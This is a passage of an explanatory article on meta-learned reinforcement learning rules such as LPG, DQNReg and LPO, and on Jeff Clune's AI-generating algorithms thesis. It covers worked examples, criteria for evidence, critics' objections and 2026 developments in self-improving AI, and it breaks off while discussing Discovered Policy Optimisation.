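# Meta-learned learning rules as evidence for AI-generating algorithms and automated AI research

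## What is a meta-learned learning rule?

A meta-learned learning rule is a procedure for training AI agents that was found by a computer search rather than designed by a researcher. The idea belongs to reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Researchers have mostly designed RL training procedures by hand, which *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) describes as taking years of manual research. Over the past decade, several groups have instead had a computer propose a procedure, train agents with it, measure how well they do, revise the procedure based on the results, and repeat. Google DeepMind's DiscoRL, published in 2025, came from such a search. These rules bear on how far AI could take over the design of its own learning methods, and on how well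 people could oversee agents trained by a procedure nobody wrote.

### Agents, rewards and rules

An agent is a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot. At each step it observes the current state, picks an action and receives a numerical reward. Its policy is the function that maps a state to a probability for each available action. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes the network's parameters, θ. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, such as one play of a game. Rewards are usually discounted, so that a reward received after t steps is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number between 0 and 1. The goal of training is a policy with the highest possible expected return.

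A learning rule, or update rule, uses the agent's experience to change its parameters θ. Most rules do this with a loss function, which takes the current parameters and some recent experience and returns a number to minimize. Training computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) and moves θ a small step in the opposite direction. Choosing a loss takes unusual care in RL because the agent has no differentiable measure of its own performance, so the designer has to pick a substitute.

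Two hand-designed rules, DQN and PPO, come up often in this literature. DQN (deep Q-network) trains a network to estimate the return that will follow each possible action, and the agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Its loss pulls each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the best next action. PPO (proximal policy optimization) changes the policy directly, making actions more probable if they turned out better than expected and less probable if they turned out worse. Its loss clips the ratio between an action's new and old probability, which removes the incentive for very large changes in a single update (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017).

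*Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning with an Objective Discovered Online* (Xu, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2020) points out that deep RL algorithms all run gradient descent and differ mainly in the objective that an expert chose for them. The objective is therefore the natural thing to search over.

### Two nested problems

Suppose the loss has adjustable numbers of its own, written η. One step of training is then

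θ' = θ − α∇L_η(θ, data)

where α is the learning rate, or step size. This is the inner loop: one agent's training under a given rule. It repeats the step N times, from the starting parameters θ₀ to the final θ_N, and researchers call the whole run a lifetime. The outer loop chooses η. In the formulation of Oh and colleagues it looks for

η* = the η that maximizes the average of J(θ_N)

where J is the expected return, and the average runs over a collection of environments and over random starting parameters. The outer loop ignores how low the loss L_η gets. Only the trained agent's return counts.

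The environments in that average are the meta-training tasks. Researchers then judge the rule on unseen meta-test tasks, because the search fits a rule to its training tasks much as ordinary training fits a network to its data. In *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023) explain that the discovered rule can need far less experience to train an agent, but the search itself requires a great deal of experience and the resulting rule may be less general. They also note that human effort shifts from writing the algorithm to building the training environments and deciding which parts of the algorithm the search may alter.

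A search can also use a single task. Xu and colleagues (2020) adjusted η while a single agent was training, separately on each of 57 Atari games. Each resulting rule suits one agent and one game, whereas Oh and colleagues wanted one rule that would work for many.

### What the search produces

A discovered rule can be a symbolic formula, a neural network or a piece of program code.

A learning rule written as a formula is the easiest kind for a person to read. The search stores each formula as a tree of operations and variables, changes nodes at random, swaps branches between trees and keeps the formulas that train good agents. Co-Reyes and colleagues evolved RL loss functions this way. According to the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023), their method discarded the oldest formulas in the population instead of the worst, so a formula that scored well once by luck had to score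 well again to stay in. This kind of search can need many trials. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, cite the search behind Lion, a formula for training neural networks in general, which went through 30,000 candidates in a single run even though it started from hand-designed formulas. In RL, each trial means training an agent in a simulator, which is slow. They left direct formula search out of their experiments for this sort of reason, and instead fitted formulas to the outputs of an already trained network.

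When the rule is a neural network, η is the network's weights. The rule that Oh and colleagues found, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), is a recurrent network that reads a stretch of the agent's experience backwards. At each time step it receives the reward, a flag for the end of the episode, the discount factor, the probability the agent gave to the action it took, and the agent's prediction vectors for the current and next states. It outputs a number that determines how to shift the action's probability, and a target for the prediction vector. Nobody fixes in advance what the predictions should mean. Because the screen image and the list of possible actions are not among the inputs, the same network can train agents in quite different environments. But LPG is an opaque rule, meaning that it consists only of weights, with no formula to read.

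A network can replace only part of the update. In Learned Policy Optimisation (LPO), one of the rules that Goldie and colleagues study, it replaces only PPO's drift function, which penalizes large policy changes. LPO's designers constrained the network so that the penalty is never negative and is zero when the policy has not changed. These constraints give LPO a theoretical guarantee of convergence. LPG has no comparable guarantee, but it can represent a wider range of rules.

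Program code is the most flexible of the three. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, search over executable update rules, using a language model to propose edits. Code can't be adjusted in small continuous steps, so the only way to judge a candidate is to run it, and they gave each one 25 full training runs (five random seeds in each of five environments).

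All three differ from another line of work also called meta-RL. In RL², the method of Duan and colleagues (2016), the agent is a recurrent network that receives its own past actions and rewards as inputs. An ordinary RL algorithm trains its weights slowly, over many tasks. Afterwards the weights can stay fixed, and the agent adapts to a new task through its activations alone, which carry over from one episode to the next. *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) relies on the same effect, and the learning procedure that emerges in the network's activity can differ sharply from the algorithm that trained it. The outer loop here produces an agent that can adapt, but it doesn't produce a separate rule that someone could use to train a different agent from scratch, as they could with a discovered rule.

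### A rule with one number in it

The two main ways of searching for η are easiest to see in a case small enough for pencil and paper. Let the agent have a single parameter θ, and let its true score be J = −(θ − 3)². The best possible agent has θ = 3 and scores 0. The untrained agent starts at θ = 0 and scores −9. The learning rule is

θ' = θ + 0.5(η − θ)

so each update moves θ halfway towards an internal target η. (This is the general update above with the loss ½(η − θ)² and α = 0.5.) The rule has no access to the number 3. The 2020 paper by Xu and colleagues uses the same design on a large scale: a network puts out a target, and the loss pulls the agent's predictions towards it.

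Start with η = 1. One update gives θ' = 0.5 and J = −6.25. Would a different η have been better? The meta-gradient, the derivative of the trained agent's performance with respect to the rule's parameters, gives the answer. Xu, van Hasselt and Silver (2018), in *Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, obtain it from the chain rule:

dJ/dη = dJ/dθ' × dθ'/dη = 5 × 0.5 = 2.5

The first factor is how much the score improves as θ' rises, and the second is how much θ' rises with η. A meta-step of size 0.4 changes η from 1 to 1 + 0.4 × 2.5 = 2. The agent, restarted at 0, now reaches θ' = 1 and scores −4. The next meta-step takes η to 2.8. In a real environment J has no known formula, so Xu and colleagues estimated the first factor from experience that the update had not used.

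Evolution finds the same direction without calculus. If one agent trains with η = 1.2 and another with η = 0.8, they score −5.76 and −6.76. Dividing the difference in score, 1, by the difference in η, 0.4, again gives 2.5. For rules with many parameters, *Evolved Policy Gradients* (Houthooft et al., 2018) used evolution strategies, a method that works on this principle. The outer loop makes many copies of the loss function's parameters and adds random noise to each. Each copy trains an agent from scratch on a randomly drawn task, and the outer loop then shifts the parameters towards the noise in the copies whose agents earned high final returns. Formulas and code need a cruder kind of evolution, with mutation and selection, because you can't add a little noise to a program.

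Each method has a drawback. Evolution must train a complete agent to get each score. Meta-gradients get more information from each run, but computing them means working backwards through every update, because η affects all of them. Memory runs out long before a realistic lifetime ends. Oh and colleagues therefore cut the calculation off after K updates, with K smaller than N, so the search optimizes the agent's return K updates ahead rather than at the end of its lifetime.

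### Longer lifetimes

That cut can change which rule is best. In the example, further meta-steps would move η past 3, the value that matches the true optimum. One update covers only half the distance to the target, so an agent that gets a single update reaches 3 only if the target is 6. For a one-step lifetime, η = 6 is therefore the best rule, with a score of 0, while η = 3 leaves the agent at 1.5 with a score of −2.25.

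Now let the agent go on training under the one-step rule. After k updates it stands at η(1 − 0.5ᵏ).

| Updates in the lifetime | θ when η = 6 | J when η = 6 | Best η for this lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 4.5 | −2.25 | 4 |
| 3 | 5.25 | −5.06 | 3.43 |
| 5 | 5.81 | −7.91 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 5.99 | −8.96 | 3.003 |
| no limit | 6 | −9 | 3 |

With enough updates, the rule that was perfect for one step drives θ to 6 and the score to −9, the same score the untrained agent started with. This happens because the search fitted the rule to different lifetimes from these.

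Something similar happens with real networks. In *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization*, Wu, Ren and colleagues (2018) tuned learning rates for ordinary neural network training by looking a limited number of steps ahead. Even with 100 steps of lookahead, the search chose learning rates too small by several orders of magnitude. Small steps damp the noise and so lower the loss at once, but they also stop the slow progress that would lower it further later. This is not quite the failure in the table. Wu and colleagues prove that in a noisy quadratic problem with a single parameter, the greedy learning rate is also the best one over any horizon, so the failure in the table comes from the target rather than the short horizon.

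A short-sighted search does not always do harm. Xu and colleagues (2018) adjusted the discount factor and a related setting during training, and remarked that counting only the immediate effect "may often be sufficient". The harm seems to depend on what the search can change, since a rule that controls the whole update can go wrong in more ways than one that controls a discount factor.

The most direct test on whole learning rules comes from *Discovering Temporally-Aware Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Jackson, Lu and colleagues, 2024), which gave LPG two extra inputs, the fraction of the lifetime already past and the lifetime's total length. (In the example, this would be like giving the rule the number of updates to come, so that it picks η from the last column.) Evolution, which scored agents at the end of their full lifetimes, found a rule that adapted to lifetime length, so that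 agents with longer lifetimes kept exploring for longer. On one held-out task, this rule got agents to their best performance in an eighth of the training steps that plain LPG needed. Truncated meta-gradients found a rule that showed no consistent adaptation, and its agents earned lower returns at every lifetime length. The comparison used small grid worlds, so it is fairly strong evidence that truncation hurts but weaker evidence of how much it would hurt elsewhere.

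The example also shows that the target inside a rule can differ from the goal of the search. The goal was θ = 3, but the search found a rule that moves θ toward 6. Someone who inspected the rule and took 6 for the agent's final state would be right if the agent trained for a long time, but wrong if it took only one step. The difference can be greater in larger systems. In most of their tasks, the loss network of Houthooft and colleagues does not receive the environment's reward. It uses states, actions and the agent's policy, and the reward is used only in the outer loop, to select loss functions.

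Hand-designed rules also have internal targets that differ from the true goal. RL researchers routinely set the discount factor below 1 even when they care about the distant future, because agents often learn better that way. But they know which number they changed and roughly why it helps. A search that encodes an equivalent trick in a network's weights provides no such explanation. Jackson and colleagues themselves warn that automating the design of learning reduces people's knowledge of how the learning works.

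## What does the AI-generating algorithms thesis claim, and what would count as evidence?

In *AI-GAs* (2019), the computer scientist Jeff Clune proposed that the fastest way to general AI, meaning roughly AI at least as smart as humans, may be to build an algorithm that learns how to produce it. He called this an AI-generating algorithm (AI-GA). Such an algorithm would have to find good learning rules, so experiments in which algorithms discover such rules already test one part of the idea.

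### The manual path and the alternative

Clune calls the usual approach the manual path and divides it into two phases. In the first, researchers look for the pieces that intelligence needs. In the second, they must combine those pieces into one working machine. He lists almost sixty candidate pieces and says the list is far from complete. Several are parts of RL learning rules, such as value functions, discount factors and trust regions (limits on how far one update may move a policy).

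Most machine learning papers add or refine a single piece. Clune thinks that researchers rarely discuss the second phase, combining the pieces, and that it would be extremely hard. A piece may help when combined with some pieces and fail with others, and the finished machine might have hundreds of them, many of them black boxes. The successful combinations he cites had around six to thirteen pieces. He also doubts that a research culture of small teams publishing a few papers a year suits a project on the scale of the Apollo program.

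An AI-GA would learn the pieces and how to combine them at the same time. Clune gives two main reasons to think this could work, and the first is historical. Early researchers in computer vision tried to program sight directly. Later they designed features by hand, such as HOG and SIFT (formulas that summarize the edges and textures in part of an image), and let a learning algorithm decide how to use them. From about 2012, neural networks that learned the whole process from images did better. Clune sees the same sequence in speech recognition and translation. He thought it had begun for network architectures too, because an automated search had produced the best published results on CIFAR and ImageNet, two image benchmarks for which people had spent years optimizing networks by hand. He expects the trend to reach "the machinery of machine learning itself".

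His other reason is that Darwinian evolution, a simple algorithm with no understanding of what it makes, produced the human mind. So an algorithm has generated general intelligence at least once, while nobody has yet built it by hand.

### Three pillars

Clune divides the work into three pillars, all of which an AI-GA needs: learning network architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which agents learn.

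Discovered rules belong to the second pillar, though they are not its main examples in Clune's paper. He describes two families of methods there, and neither produces a separate rule. The first, which MAML made famous, searches for starting weights from which ordinary gradient descent can learn a new task quickly. The second is the recurrent-network approach of RL². Learned loss functions appear only in his long list of pieces, with Evolved Policy Gradients as the example. Still, a search that outputs a whole update rule fits the phrase "learning the learning algorithms" at least as well as a search for starting weights does.

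Clune considers the third pillar the hardest and the least studied. He argues that rewarding an environment for making agents more intelligent would not work because for most of the process there would be no measurable progress to reward, just as selecting bacteria by IQ score could not produce intelligence. He prefers open-ended algorithms, which keep producing new challenges along with solutions to them. His group's first attempt, POET, pairs obstacle courses with simulated walking robots. When a robot does well enough on its course, POET makes a slightly changed copy of the course and keeps it if it is neither too hard nor too easy for the current robots. Robots also move between courses, and one trained on another course sometimes outperforms a robot that was stuck. But POET can only make obstacle courses, so it could never teach an agent chess, however long it ran.

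Clune thinks the AI-GA path is more likely than the manual path to reach general AI first, but he is highly uncertain, and in his abstract he calls the two approaches "roughly equally promising". He also argues that even a 1–5% chance of the AI-GA path getting there first would justify more funding. In the near to middle term, he expects the manual path to produce better systems, as hand-designed features such as HOG and SIFT did before 2012.

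### Forerunners

The idea of learning to learn is much older. In his diploma thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning*, Schmidhuber (1987) argued that no small set of algorithms captures learning, and that a system should therefore both solve each problem and improve the strategies it uses to solve it. He wanted more than one level of improvement. One of his designs, as Schmidhuber (2017) described it, applied genetic programming (the evolution of program code) to itself. The diploma thesis offered more inspiration than results, and Schmidhuber wrote that the machines of the time were clearly too weak for the self-reference he was after.

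The argument from computing power comes from Richard Sutton, a founder of modern RL. *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) reviews 70 years of AI and concludes that general methods that exploit computation are eventually the most effective. Chess programs beat the world champion with massive search, and Go programs did the same twenty years later with search and self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat methods built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. Each time, building in human knowledge helped at first and then held progress back. Sutton concluded that researchers should build in "only the meta-methods" that can discover such knowledge. Clune cited him in support two months later. But Sutton's cases all concern knowledge about a domain, and in none of them did a computer discover the learning algorithm.

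### Six claims

People who cite discovered rules as evidence for the thesis may have different claims in mind. Here are six, from weakest to strongest.

1. A search can find a useful rule at all. For this it is enough that agents trained from scratch with the rule earn clearly more than untrained agents, over several random seeds. The evidence would count against the claim if searches returned rules no better than random ones, or worked only when researchers started them from a hand-designed rule.

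2. The rule can contain something new. A search that ended up with DQN's loss would have worked without inventing anything. Better evidence would be a component that no published rule has, and whose removal makes the trained agents worse. Much depends on the freedom of the search. One that only adjusts the discount factor can't come up with a new kind of prediction, whereas the search for LPG could.

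3. The rule works, without changes, on tasks that the search never used. A move from grid worlds to Atari is a harder test than a move from one Atari game to another, and longer lifetimes or larger networks are tests too. It would count against the claim if agents fell behind those trained with DQN or PPO as the tasks became less familiar, or if the rule worked only after someone had retuned it on the test tasks.

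4. Rules improve when the search gets more compute and more environments. One impressive run can't show this. Researchers would have to repeat the same search at several sizes and score every resulting rule on the same held-out tasks. A curve that keeps rising supports the claim. A curve that flattens, or that rises only on the meta-training tasks, counts against it. Compute and environments also need to vary separately, because otherwise nobody can tell which of them helped.

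5. Discovered rules beat well-tuned hand design at an acceptable cost. A fair comparison gives both sides the same network, the same amount of experience and the same effort at tuning. If tuning PPO properly closes the gap, the claim fails. The cost of the search counts as well, although later uses can share it. A search that costs as much as 1,000 ordinary training runs, and finds a rule that halves the cost of each run, pays for itself after 2,000 runs. That is cheap for a rule that a whole field adopts and a terrible bargain for a single agent.

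6. Each discovery speeds up the next. Say the first round of discovery takes time T, and each later round takes r times as long as the one before. For r below 1, n rounds then take T(1 − rⁿ)/(1 − r) in total. With r = 0.5, any number of rounds would fit into 2T, provided there was always something left to discover. With r = 1 there is no acceleration. To measure r, researchers would run the second round both with and without the products of the first. If the two took equally long, the evidence would count against the claim.

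Better RL rules don't automatically lower r. Agents in a new search train with that search's candidate rules, so a rule found earlier helps only if the new search starts from it or uses it in the outer loop.

A rule could satisfy the first three claims and still fit the manual path, because researchers could add it to their list of pieces, and Clune expects this sort of borrowing. His thesis differs from ordinary progress in betting that search makes better use of growing compute than people do, so the fourth claim matters most. Losing to well-tuned PPO would not refute the thesis yet, because he predicts that hand-designed systems will stay ahead for a while. The thesis is therefore hard to test through contests alone, and scaling curves that stayed flat would be much stronger evidence against it.

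### Objections

Critics point out that people always remain part of the process. In *A Better Lesson*, a reply to Sutton, the roboticist Rodney Brooks called it "terribly myopic" to count the human ingenuity that a method saves and ignore the ingenuity it requires elsewhere. The RL researcher Shimon Whiteson made a similar case. According to KDnuggets' *Compute Goes Brrr* (2020), both hold that all of Sutton's supposedly knowledge-free examples depended on a great deal of human design. Modern vision networks, for instance, rely on convolution, which builds in the assumption that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Sutton concedes in his essay that these networks keep convolution and certain invariances.

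Clune concedes that AI-GA researchers might also have to supply the types of artificial neuron, the populations of agents and the scheme by which agents move between environments. He hypothesizes that this list is shorter than the manual one, and therefore quicker to complete. The objection that people still supply the parts is strong for existing discovered rules. People designed LPG's inputs, network and outputs, and chose its environments. Clune's third pillar is meant to address the choice of environments, but a search on hand-picked tasks provides no evidence that it works.

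The historical trend may also not extend to learning algorithms. In the most famous case of learning replacing design, vision researchers gave up HOG and SIFT for networks that learned their own features, but those networks learned by gradient descent, which people had designed. The feedback also differs, because a network learning features gets a correction from every labeled image, whereas a search for a learning rule may get only one score per trained agent.

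Architecture search is a better precedent, since each trial also requires a training run, and in 2019 it was beating hand design on image benchmarks. Its record since then has been more mixed than Clune expected when he predicted that it would replace design by hand "in the years and decades to come". Most large language models use the transformer, which human researchers designed in 2017. The trend is a reason to run the experiment on learning rules, but it is a weak basis for predicting the result.

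According to the Alignment Forum entry *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated that computers would need more than a century of Moore's Law to match the computation behind the entire evolution of intelligence. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, they also point out that anyone who asks how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did, even if evolution produces it on only one planet in a trillion. Evolution's success on Earth therefore proves that intelligence can evolve, but is little evidence of how hard it is to produce. Shulman and Bostrom look for other evidence that could still support the evolutionary argument, such as the timing of evolutionary steps and traits that evolved more than once.

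Clune claims only an existence proof, which the objection about compute does not refute. He predicts that researchers will find out what made evolution work and use orders of magnitude less compute by copying only that. He calls it an open question whether enough compute will arrive before the manual path succeeds. The objection matters less for the second pillar alone, because a search for a learning rule does not have to recreate the history of life. Even the search that produced Lion used a tiny amount of compute compared with evolution.

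### A shorter route through human data

Clune has since changed his view on how much compute AI-GAs need. In his slides for *Open-ended Agent Learning in the Era of Foundation Models*, which cite work from 2024, he says AI-GAs are possible without a planet-sized computer, by building on human data. Foundation models are large networks trained on broad collections of text, images or video. He grants that meta-learning from scratch could in theory teach agents to explore, but says "it might take forever".

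One of his examples is Video Pre-Training, which trained a network to imitate people playing Minecraft, using about 70,000 hours of video. RL then trained it to make a diamond pickaxe, which takes a human player around 20 minutes and 24,000 actions. Another example is OMNI, in which a language model chooses which tasks an agent should try next. Measures of learning progress alone can't do this well, because an agent could make progress forever by learning more digits of π. A language model trained on human writing can identify such tasks as dull. A successor, OMNI-EPIC, writes code for new environments and their rewards.

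Most of this progress concerns environments and exploration. Clune has not dropped the second pillar, though, since the slides count RL algorithms among the things that learned solutions eventually do better than people. Using human data is not a complete reversal either, because the 2019 paper already suggested giving an environment generator access to the internet. But it weakens the analogy with evolution, which had no human culture to copy. An AI-GA that starts from a model of human writing also depends more on people than one that "bootstraps itself up from scratch", as Clune put it in 2019. Larger models would still need open-ended search if *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) is right that open-endedness is unlikely to appear just from training on bigger datasets. A system would also have to create and test its own knowledge.

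By 2026 the claim had become broader and more confident. Clune, in *Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks*, treats "AI-generating algorithms" and "self-improving AI" as the same thing. He is a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, a company valued at more than US$4 billion according to The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026). Recursive's website describes a trend of "AI-driven processes" replacing hand-designed methods, and says self-improving AI will be the fastest path to superintelligence, where the 2019 paper had said "may". Clune is more cautious. He told Schlak (2026), in *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*, that he gives self-improving AI about a 10% chance within two years and 50% within five. As a co-founder, he has a stake in self-improving AI, and his forecasts don't come from a measured value of r.

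The new name, "self-improvement", also covers many different things. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026) lists models that revise their own answers, models that train on their own output, agents that rewrite their own code and systems that carry out AI research. A learning rule found by meta-gradients does not fit any of these descriptions.

Zitong Yang, who wrote his Stanford doctoral dissertation on self-improving AI, told Schlak that people still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and that the real gap is verification, because AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results. Searches for RL rules largely avoid the verification problem, because the outer loop can rank rules by their agents' returns without human judgment. They still rely on people to decide what to improve, since a person chose the environments and the score.

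## Did the early searches invent anything new?

Between 2018 and 2022, five projects searched for RL learning rules in different ways. Each found a rule that trained good agents on at least some tasks, so a search can clearly produce something useful. It is harder to say whether any of the rules were new. A rule can look original and still be equivalent to a published idea, and three of the five projects produced an opaque network, which is hard to compare with known rules.

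### Learned losses for simulated robots

*Evolved Policy Gradients* used a small neural network as the loss function and evolved its weights. The agents controlled simulated robots whose bodies or goals changed from one run to the next, such as a one-legged hopper with random friction and limb thickness. In each of 5,000 rounds, each of 256 workers trained an agent from scratch. At about 8,200 steps per agent, the hopper search took roughly ten billion simulated steps. New agents then learned faster with the evolved loss than with PPO.

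Some of their behavior looked inventive. In one task, the hopper was rewarded for hopping forwards in some runs and backwards in others. PPO agents mostly got stuck, while agents with the evolved loss tried both directions and then settled on the right one, although nobody had written an exploration bonus. The loss also worked on targets outside those used in the search. After a search that used only targets to the right of a four-legged robot, it could still train the robot to reach targets on the left.

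But for the first 500 rounds of the search, the researchers mixed a hand-designed policy loss, such as PPO's, into the evolved one and gradually faded it out. At the end of the search, the evolved loss's gradients still had a rank correlation of about 0.5 with PPO's. That correlation leaves plenty of room for something new, but nobody extracted a mechanism from the weights to compare with published ones.

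Kirsch, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2019), in *Improving Generalization in Meta Reinforcement Learning using Learned Objectives*, wanted a loss that would work on entirely different robots. Their method, MetaGenRL, gives each agent a critic, a network that estimates the return following an action. MetaGenRL calculates how a small change to the loss would change the policy, and how that would change the critic's estimate. This makes the search much more efficient, because it doesn't have to train an agent to the end to score a loss. The search used 12 million steps across 20 agents. On the same tasks, the evolutionary method had not found a good loss after a billion steps.

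MetaGenRL, which builds on the hand-designed rule DDPG, searched for a loss function using a running robot (Cheetah) and a lunar lander. Hoppers trained with the resulting loss reached an average return of 2,363, compared with 1,894 for PPO and 2,718 for DDPG with some later improvements. The gap with DDPG was much larger on Cheetah, where the learned loss gave a return of 2,552 and DDPG gave 8,315.

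MetaGenRL was given one of the central ideas of RL, because its critic learns by a standard hand-designed rule. When Kirsch and colleagues removed the critic's estimates from the inputs to the loss, agents made no meaningful progress. They also prevented the loss from simply copying DDPG, so it does something else. They say it is hard to tell whether the loss contains known techniques for reducing noise, but unlikely that it rediscovered them. The loss may well use a new mechanism, but it could also be using an imprecise version of an old one.

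### Evolution rediscovers DQN

*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) searched for formulas instead of networks. Each candidate was a graph of up to 20 operations that took the state, action, reward and discount factor as inputs and output a single number, the loss. The operations included addition, maximum, logarithm and applying a neural network. In each cycle, the search picked 25 graphs at random from its population of 300 and added a copy of the best of those with one operation changed.

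Two filters saved computing time. The first reused an earlier candidate's score if a new one gave the same outputs on ten random inputs. By the end of the search, about 70% of proposals were such duplicates. The second filter required the remaining candidates to first train an agent to balance a pole on a cart (CartPole), and roughly 40% of them failed. A full search took about 72 hours on 300 processors and covered around 20,000 programs.

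Starting from random graphs, with CartPole and a lunar lander as training tasks, the search arrived at

L = (Q(s, a) − (r + γ max Q_targ(s′, a′)))²

where Q(s, a) is the estimated return for action a in state s, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, and the maximum runs over the next actions a′. Q_targ is a copy of the network that updates only now and then, which keeps the target steady. This is exactly DQN's loss. It is a form of temporal-difference (TD) learning, in which an agent corrects a prediction using the reward it has just received and its own next prediction, without waiting for the episode to end. Researchers had used TD learning for decades, so this was a rediscovery and nothing more. With CartPole as the only task, the search returned the same formula without the discount factor γ.

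### DQNReg, term by term

The more interesting formulas appeared when Co-Reyes and colleagues put DQN's loss into the starting population. This raised the final training performance by 40% compared with a random start. One of the formulas, DQNReg, is short:

L = δ² + 0.1 Q(s, a)

Here δ is the difference between the estimate Q(s, a) and its target, Y = r + γ max Q_targ(s′, a′), so the first term, δ², is the same as DQN's loss and pulls the estimate towards the target. The second term pushes the estimate down, whatever the target is.

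Lower estimates are desirable because DQN takes the highest of several noisy estimates, which tends to be too high. Suppose two actions are both worth 0, and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger estimate is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5 instead of 0. Double DQN, which researchers designed by hand in 2015, addresses the same problem.

A line of algebra shows what the extra term does. With the target held fixed, as in DQN, the derivative of the loss with respect to the estimate is

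2(Q − Y) + 0.1 = 2(Q − (Y − 0.05))

This is the derivative of DQN's own loss with the target lowered by 0.05. Since the reward is part of the target, DQNReg is the same as plain DQN with 0.05 deducted from every reward. In the grid worlds, finishing a task usually earns 1, so over twenty steps the deductions cancel the whole reward, ignoring discounting. The deduction also explains why Co-Reyes and colleagues found that DQNReg's estimates stay well below the true values and never converge to them. The estimates are accurate for a slightly different task, in which the reward at every step is 0.05 lower.

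Designers of RL tasks often give agents a small penalty per step to make them finish quickly. The penalty can also encourage exploration. If value estimates start near zero and the agent hasn't yet found a reward, the estimate for each action it tries falls below those for untried actions, so it tries those instead. This may partly explain why DQNReg solved a few grid worlds in which the other rules earned no reward at all, although Co-Reyes and colleagues attribute its success to correcting overestimates.

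The term matters. In the search that produced DQNReg, the formula scored 3.907 out of a possible 4 on the training tasks, while plain δ² scored 2.28. Two of ten repeat searches found the same formula, so it was not a fluke. Two others found formulas that did equally well but were harder to interpret. The number 0.1 is less impressive than it looks, because "multiply by one tenth" was on the list of available operations. On four Atari games, DQNReg scored higher than DQN, double DQN and PPO, but the scores for those three came from earlier papers, not from runs under the same conditions.

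Co-Reyes and colleagues compare DQNReg with conservative Q-learning and Munchausen DQN, two human-designed rules published in 2020 that also adjust DQN-style estimates. They take the resemblance as a sign that the search finds structures people are exploring by hand. DQNClipped, a second and longer formula from their searches, lowers estimates mainly early in training and otherwise behaves like DQN. Like DQNReg, it is a variant of known ideas. DQNReg is useful, and apparently nobody had written it in this form, but a researcher could have got the same effect by changing the reward.

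### Predictions with no preset meaning

The search for LPG, a year earlier, left much more open because nobody had fixed what the agent's predictions should mean. The agent outputs 30 numbers as its predictions for each state. These are useless at the start of the search because they affect the policy only if LPG learns to use them. The search therefore had to simultaneously find what the agent should predict and how to use the predictions.

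Oh and colleagues trained LPG on 15 toy tasks of three kinds: small grids with objects in fixed places, similar grids with objects in random places, and chains of states in which the first action determines a reward that arrives only at the end. The search ran 960 agents in parallel for about ten billion steps in total and took about a day on a 16-core TPU, a Google chip for neural networks.

To find out what the 30 numbers had come to represent, Oh and colleagues froze a policy in a new grid world and let LPG update only the predictions. Some of the numbers grew large near rewards, and the large values then spread to neighboring states, as the value function (the expected return from each state) does under TD learning. The researchers also trained a small network to compute the true values from the 30 numbers. It did almost as well as a network given the estimates of a standard TD method.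 It could also recover the values for lower discount factors, which give less weight to distant rewards. The single number from the TD method did not contain enough information for that.

So LPG reinvented something that works like a value function but holds more information. Jackson and colleagues note that such a vector could also encode things other than values, such as which states the agent has visited. But the test shows only that the vector contains information about several horizons, not that LPG uses it. Predicting returns over several horizons was also not new, since researchers had built agents that did this before 2020.

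A comparison with LPG-V, a restricted version of LPG, gives better evidence that the new predictions mattered. LPG-V used an ordinary hand-designed value function and learned only how to update the policy. It did much worse than LPG on the training tasks and was not clearly better than A2C, a standard hand-designed rule that pairs a policy with a value function. LPG beat A2C on most of these tasks.

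The full rule then trained agents on 57 Atari games. These were far more complex than the toy tasks, most of which were small enough for the agent to be a simple table. The agents beat human scores on 14 games. LPG did worse than A2C overall but better on a few games. The transfer involved some tuning to Atari. Oh and colleagues picked the version of the rule that did best on two Atari games, Breakout and Boxing, and added a hand-designed baseline term for Atari, which helped slightly.

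People still designed the structure around LPG's predictions, so *Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) describes LPG as a generalization of actor-critic methods, the family that includes A2C, with the learned vector in place of the value function. The search also needed several hand-designed penalties to stay stable, and its outer loop computed the meta-gradients using A2C, including its value functions. LPG had no access to those value functions. Its learned predictions are partly a rediscovery and partly new, and of the five projects it comes closest to finding a basic concept that people had not specified in advance.

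### A learned function becomes a formula

In *Discovered Policy Optimisation*, Lu, Kuba and colleagues (2022) instead searched for only a small part of PPO, the drift function, which LPO replaces with a network. This penalty depends on only two inputs for each action, r and A. The ratio r is the action's new probability divided by its old one. The advantage A measures how much better the action is than the agent's average, and they rescaled it within each batch of experience. Because the learned function has only two inputs, one can draw it as a map.

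The search started close to PPO's own penalty and could have stayed there if that penalty had been the best possible. It trained 32 candidates in each of 672 generations, about 21,500 training runs, on a single task with a four-legged robot. This took two days on four GPUs. The resulting rule, LPO, also trained better agents than PPO in most of the other robot tasks.

Lu and colleagues then studied the map, picked out two features and wrote a formula that reproduces them:

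f = max(0, (r − 1)A − 2 tanh((r − 1)A/2)) if A ≥ 0

f = max(0, A log r − 0.6 tanh(A log r/0.6)) if A < 0

The rule with this penalty is called Discovered Policy Optimisation (DPO). For each action, it maximizes rA − f, so a good action (A above 0) becomes more likely until the penalty f largely offsets any further gain in rA.

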